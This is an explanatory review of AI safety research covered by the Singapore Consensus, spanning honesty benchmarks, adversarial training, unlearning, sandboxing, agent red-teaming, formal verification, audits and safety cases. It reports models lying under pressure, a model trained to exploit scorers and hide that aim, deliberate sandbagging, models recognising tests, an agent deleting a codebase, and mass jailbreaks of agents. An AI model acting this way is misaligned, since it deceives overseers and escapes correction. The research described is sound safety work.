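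More knowledge doesn't guarantee honesty either. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as a match between a model's beliefs and the facts, and lying as making a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is meant to mislead. It treats the answer a model gives consistently, when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, as the model's belief. It then tests the model under pressure, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for someone who would benefit from a falsehood. Of ten leading models, the worst lied in 63% of cases and the best in 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but if anything less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, and some of the "lies" were misleading text that a user had asked for, which many people would call a different fault. The distinction between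 accuracy and honesty is still important for design, because a developer who rewards only correct answers could easily mistake a better-informed model for a more honest one.

### Training against the worst case

Good conduct in ordinary use is not enough if a cleverly worded request can undo it. Ordinary training looks for weights, written θ, that keep a model's average loss low. The loss L measures how badly the model handles a request x. Adversarial training replaces each request with the variant that the model handles worst:

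minimise over θ: the average over x of max { L(θ, x′) : x′ in S(x) }

Here S(x) is the set of variants the developer wants to defend against, such as different wordings. Suppose a harmful request has three wordings. Model A has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 on them, and model B has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Model A has the lower average loss (0.40 versus 0.53), but its worst-case loss is 1.0, compared with 0.6 for model B. Adversarial training therefore favours B, even though B does worse on the two easy wordings.

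Developers can't test every possible wording, so they train on the failures they find, and people keep finding new ones. The 2026 drafters call adversarial training a standard but flawed defence, though they add that developers' efforts have made safeguards much harder to get around.

With an open-weight model, an attacker can alter the model itself, so the worst case ranges over changes δ to the weights:

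minimise over θ: the average over x of max { L(θ + δ, x) : δ in D }

The set D contains the changes that a tamperer has the resources to make. If D has no limits, no defence can work, because the tamperer could replace the weights with those of a different model. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of how many resources tampering requires. Casper and colleagues accept this, writing that practical techniques can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

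They also point out that a developer can't take back a model once its weights are public. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it can't withdraw its larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Filters outside the model don't help much either, because users can switch them off.

Unlearning, which starts from a model that already knows the unwanted subject, has an objective with two parts:

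minimise over θ: F(θ) + λR(θ)

The forget term F is low when the model does badly on the unwanted subject, and the retain term R is low when the model does as well as before on everything else. λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ is too small, the model loses general ability, and if λ is too large, the model keeps the unwanted knowledge.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on one model. Before unlearning, the model scored 70% on a four-option test of knowledge related to bioweapons. Afterwards, the eight unlearned versions scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. But 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading methods. Under the most effective tampering, seven of the eight versions returned to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but unlearning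 had left it barely able to hold a conversation. The most likely explanation is that unlearning mostly hides knowledge that pretraining has built deep into the model, which would also explain why the effects of filtering last longer.

### Dozens of steps or several hundred

In the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning could often undo the best tamper-resistance techniques in "dozens of steps". The 2026 edition puts the limit at several hundred steps. A reader could conclude from these figures that defences became about ten times stronger in a year.

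The evidence doesn't support that. The later figure comes from Casper and colleagues, who give both numbers in the same paragraph. They write that leading methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps, and that the best result in tests by someone other than a method's inventors is around several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues had already used both numbers in August 2025, writing "a few dozen steps" in their abstract and "several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer" in their introduction.

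A step is one update to the weights, and the amount of text it uses also varies. In *Deep Ignorance* a step used about 30,000 tokens, and a step in another study might use a small fraction of that. Inventors of defences often measure resistance in training examples instead and report that a defence withstands thousands of them, but outside testers usually break it much sooner. *TamperBench* (2026), a more systematic set of tests, also found that current defences added after pretraining largely fail.

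By the same standard, the 10,000-step result for data filtering needs independent confirmation, because the people who built the filter also tested it. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, co-wrote three of the main studies behind its entry on open-weight models. This is no reason to doubt the studies. *DETER*, from a separate group, also found that the effects of work done during pretraining last longer than those of work done afterwards. But the expert agreement on this point rests on fewer independent sources than a reader would assume from the list of references.

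Even 10,000 steps would not cost a determined group much, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They place more hope in the difficulty of obtaining good training material. The fairly harmless test and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Casper and colleagues are less sure that this is a real obstacle. Filtering still seems worth doing because it is cheap and deters casual misuse, but it is weak justification for releasing the weights of a model that could help someone cause mass deaths.

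The 2026 edition gives less space to three ideas from 2025. Song and colleagues had suggested teaching models false information about dangerous topics. O'Brien and colleagues tried this and found no convincing benefit, and the new entry on open-weight models leaves it out. Model editing, which makes small, precise changes to a model's behaviour, no longer has its own entry, although the chapter's outline still mentions it. Resistance to distillation has also lost its entry. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, and someone can use it to copy a closed model's abilities without its developer's consent. The drafters don't explain why they removed either entry. The removal of the distillation entry is harder to understand, because the 2025 edition reported that no existing method prevented such copying at scale without making the original model much worse.

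### Limiting what a system can do

A developer can build a less capable system so that there is less to misuse if its safeguards are removed. Both editions divide capabilities into three kinds: autonomy (acting independently), generality (working across many subjects) and intelligence (doing a task well). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has high intelligence in one field but little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawnmower has only autonomy. The drafters think systems that are high on all three are the hardest to control.

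The scheme is more useful for thinking about loss of control than about misuse. A narrow model that designs viruses would be easy to control but could be very dangerous if someone misused it. The Singapore Consensus also offers no way to measure the three properties, so a developer couldn't use the scheme to set a limit.

On autonomy, the 2025 edition called for "minimally-agentic systems", which are trained to lack agency. The 2026 edition replaces this with sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can reach and change. Unlike a minimally agentic system, which would have little tendency to pursue plans of its own, a sandboxed agent may have that tendency in full, so safety depends on the sandbox containing it. The 2026 edition gives no reason for the change, but by then companies were selling agents widely, and research on systems without agency was of little use to them.

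The 2026 edition gives the example of an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. Press reports at the time said the agent had deleted a live database. A sandbox would have helped in either case. If the agent had worked on a copy, with a person approving changes to the original, its mistake would have wasted some time but done little other harm.

Anthropic's decision to cut live web access for its internal evaluations is a stricter limit of the same kind, but it suits a laboratory better than a product. Customers buy agents to handle email or book travel, and an agent can do neither without internet access. A more practical limit for products is to restrict irreversible actions. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and two are irreversible, asking permission for those two takes very little of the user's time, while asking about all 200 would remove most of the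 benefit of having an agent.

The side effects of limiting a model's generality are largest in neighbouring subjects. In the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained to be bad at medicine, the loss rose by 4.09 on medical questions, by 0.16 on general questions and by 0.59 on biology questions, enough for biologists to notice. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the hazardous knowledge and let it consult a database of that knowledge only when it is working for users the company trusts. This would make use of the filter's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use hazardous knowledge supplied to it.

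Limiting a model's intelligence may save money, since many people use chatbots for simple questions that a smaller model can answer. But a weaker model can still help with a dangerous project that someone has split into simple questions.

The new entries on agents start from a finding that a model is often more willing to carry out harmful requests as an agent than as a chatbot. Developers therefore have to design the agent's instructions, tools and surroundings as well as the model. Teams of agents can fail in more ways. If ten agents each do one stage of a job correctly 99% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody checks the work, the whole job succeeds only about 90% of the time. Agents working for different people may also need to bargain, resist deception and avoid colluding against their users. According to the Consensus, developers don't currently train language-model agents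 for this, and methods from older research on multi-agent learning have yet to reach frontier systems. Of all the design priorities, this one has the least experimental evidence, even though the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together.

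## Verifying that systems meet the specification: evidence from tests, proofs and inspection

A developer who has filtered the training data, trained the model against attacks and put the agent in a sandbox still needs evidence that the system meets its specification. Part 2.3 of the Singapore Consensus covers three ways to get this evidence. Testing can show that a failure exists, mathematical proofs can rule out a failure given stated assumptions, and inspecting the system's internal workings can suggest why it behaves as it does, and therefore whether it is likely to continue to do so.

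### Attacks by the million

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a month-long red-teaming competition held in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents based on 22 leading models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

The 2026 edition reports this as more than 60,000 exploits against 19 production systems, which mixes up two parts of the study. The 19 models come from a follow-up test, in which the organisers ran 4,700 selected attacks on most of the original models and some new ones. With one try per rule, the models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules. Within 10 to 100 tries, most models broke nearly all of the rules.

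About 3.4% of the attempts in the competition succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 97% chance in 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. More capable models were not consistently harder to break. All these models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

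### What a clean record is worth

Suppose instead that a tester runs 10,000 randomly chosen trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.03%. For any large number of trials without a failure, the 95% bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

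| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, 10,000 trials without a failure are weak evidence against a rare but serious failure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, and concludes that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and at 95% confidence we can conclude only that the car fails less than about three times per million miles.

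Even these bounds hold only if the trials resemble actual use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would make the earlier mileage a poor guide. Attackers break the assumption deliberately. If one prompt in a million gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, a test of 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. But an attacker can search for that prompt and post it online, and the chatbot can then fail as often as people use it.

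A model that recognises tests also violates the assumption. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, according to the findings quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. This caution seems right, since even a million clean trials of such a model might measure only how it behaves in tests.

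More realistic tests help somewhat. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They report finding none in three Claude models. When they ran tasks from real deployments through their test software, the models couldn't reliably tell them from the original deployment data, but the safety-related scenarios were still somewhat recognisable. The researchers also warn that their method might not catch a sophisticated model that commits sabotage only when confident of success.

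### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof can cover every possible input, including rare ones and those an attacker might search for. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, Russell and Tegmark from the Singapore planning committee, want to build AI around such proofs. Their scheme needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

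Suppose an AI system controls a hospital drug pump. The world model describes how the amount of drug in the blood depends on the dose and the patient's weight. The specification sets a maximum for that amount. The verifier proves that, whatever the sensors read, the system never chooses a dose that would push the amount above the maximum. But if a patient's kidneys clear the drug more slowly than the world model allows for, the patient can get an overdose even though the proof is correct.

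Such errors add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the probability that the world model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 99% over 10 steps but only about 37% over 1,000.

The main objection is that nobody can formally state what safe behaviour is for a general-purpose system, or model the world well enough to verify it. A drug pump has to keep one number below a limit, but no such number defines harmful advice from a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether advice is harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world. One could require only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs.

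They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself be evidence that accurate world models are possible. Finally, they point out that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, even if no proof follows. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because a system could predict the world very well using a neural network that people can't audit and that is unusable for formal verification. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a formally analysable version of it together, but this is mainly a research vision.

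Another approach is to replace part of a neural network with ordinary code. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on 62 tasks involving lists of numbers, then tried to extract what each network had learned as a Python program. In a network trained to add binary numbers, for example, the internal states fell into four clusters, which corresponded to two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The method can then search for the simplest formula that reproduces such a pattern.

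The method solved 32 of the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, asked to write programs from examples, solved 30, and together they solved 43. Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that their networks hadn't learned perfectly, and even the hardest remaining tasks were tiny by the standards of a language model. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* cites this work under techniques for turning learned algorithms into "formally verified code", but a task counted as solved if the program gave the right answers, without any proof. The 2026 edition has only "code", which is more accurate. The 2025 edition also explains that the approach can't capture everything, since a physicist can program an algorithm to steer a rocket but can't write down how they recognise their mother.

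### Proofs about ordinary software

Formally verifying only the conventional software in an AI system avoids most of the objection. There is a lot of this software, such as the sandbox that confines an agent and the scaffolding that connects a model to its tools. Developers can prove properties of it piece by piece without defining harm or modelling society. Both editions mention this use of formal verification, and progress on it has been fast since the 2026 edition came out.

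AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems, and they can also prove properties of programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work built on fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted existing fuzzing tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail in the way the test looked for. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

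This is much stronger evidence than any number of trials without a failure, though it applies to code compiled for RISC-V processors, which few laptops or phones use. For ordinary software, it also makes formal verification more practical, so the low tractability rating that specialists gave it in the early-2025 survey is out of date.

AI can also check whether a proposed specification is true of a program. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) turned competitive programming problems into 2,045 programs with 11,533 candidate specifications. Each specification was labelled with a proof or a refutation checked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. A refutation reveals a mistake in either the program or the specification. But a true specification can still omit an important requirement. For example, if a specification for a sorting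 program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck in verification has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions. In its example, an Anthropic engineer had Claude write a formal model of the company's own toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. Their conclusion is right, though they have a commercial interest in it because they work for a company that sells verification.

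In Anthropic's July 2026 incidents, even a flawless proof about the sandbox's code would not have revealed the unintended internet connection unless someone had also checked that the real network matched the proof's assumptions. None of these results covers how the model inside the sandbox behaves.

### Auditing a model with a planted fault

Researchers inspect a model to learn about the model itself. To check whether inspection works, they need a model with a known fault. The 2025 edition calls these deliberately flawed models "model organisms", by analogy with mice in which medical researchers induce a disease to test treatments.

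For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in the automated scorers used in training, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws that it had encountered only in the documents, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of doing whatever the scorers reward. It also learned not to reveal this aim when asked.

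Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using a mix of interpretability, probing conversations and searches of the training data. The fourth could only chat with the model, as a customer would, and failed. One team's failure isn't enough to show how much access matters. The task may also have been easier than a real audit, because the training data contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. Still, the result suggests that audits could miss hidden objectives if outsiders can only chat with a model.

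Auditors did worse in a later exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests of ability, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed when an underperforming model imitated a weaker one well. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, were more promising, but the first team's training could make their results misleading. Further training on a correct example brought out the hidden abilities every time. But it sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming on purpose, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding abilities.

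### Interpretability against simpler methods

Much of the hope for interpretability has rested on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels, Tegmark and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simpler probes and found no consistent advantage, even in difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team shifted its effort away from sparse autoencoders.

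The simple probes have done better. In 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes for detecting misuse of its Gemini models. These probes need little extra computation because they reuse calculations the model already makes. Early versions worked poorly on long inputs, and the researchers got the best results for the computation used by combining improved probes with a language model that reads the text. Looking inside a model can therefore be useful in practice, but so far the crude methods have often worked better.

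Inspection is harder to replace in developers' pre-release assessments. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic looked for internal patterns linked to recognising a test and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Suppressing a pattern may affect the model in other ways too, but the experiment gives a rough idea of how much good test results depend on a model recognising that it is being tested, which is the problem Apollo ran into with Opus 4.6.

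The 2026 edition is less positive about these techniques than its predecessor, stating that it is unclear how much "unique, practical value" they offer. It also adds an entry on studying models with methods from cognitive science and psychology. One strand of this work predicts a model's behaviour from the task it learned in training. McCoy and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict text would do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. They found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was unlikely. Another strand examines whether the character a chatbot presents is stable enough to predict its behaviour in new situations. According to the edition, such work is unlikely to support very strong assurances.

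Moving "guaranteed safety by design" into verification makes sense because the guarantee comes from a proof, but it also makes it easier to forget that developers usually have to build a system with a proof in mind. The control chapter covers the written reasoning that models produce before answering, since developers mostly use it to monitor running systems. This reasoning is also evidence for verification, and METR relied on it to work out why agents attacked Hugging Face.

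The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus had an entry on deliberately flawed test models, which called this work important and cited a survey that found too little of it. The later edition removes the entry without explanation. This looks like a mistake, because without planted flaws nobody can measure how often an audit misses one.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Both editions present verification methods as sources of evidence for safety cases, in which one kind of evidence can make up for the weaknesses of another. For example, a developer arguing that an agent won't escape from its sandbox could use a proof to cover the sandbox's code and red-teaming to look for faults in the configuration and the proof's other assumptions. The developer could then use inspection to look for signs that the agent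 was holding back during red-teaming.

Two safeguards provide less assurance than their separate failure rates suggest if both can fail for the same reason. If each fails once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 times. But the combined rate could be close to one in 100 if a model can make both fail by recognising a test.

Outside review can catch some of this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, a document similar to a safety case. It agreed that the risk that the model's misaligned actions would substantially enable a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it suspected that other problematic behaviours remained undetected, and it recommended deeper investigation of the model's ability to recognise tests.

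OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, several senior managers review each case and any one of them can veto the run. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company had introduced safety cases and now required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

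Giving several managers a veto is better than letting one decide, but they all work for the company that wants to train the model. In aviation, a company must also convince a regulator. OpenAI has taken a step towards outside scrutiny. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot scheme in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. If these assessors can see weights and training data, they will have the access that the successful teams had in the hidden-objective audit, but unlike those teams, they won't know whether there is something to find.
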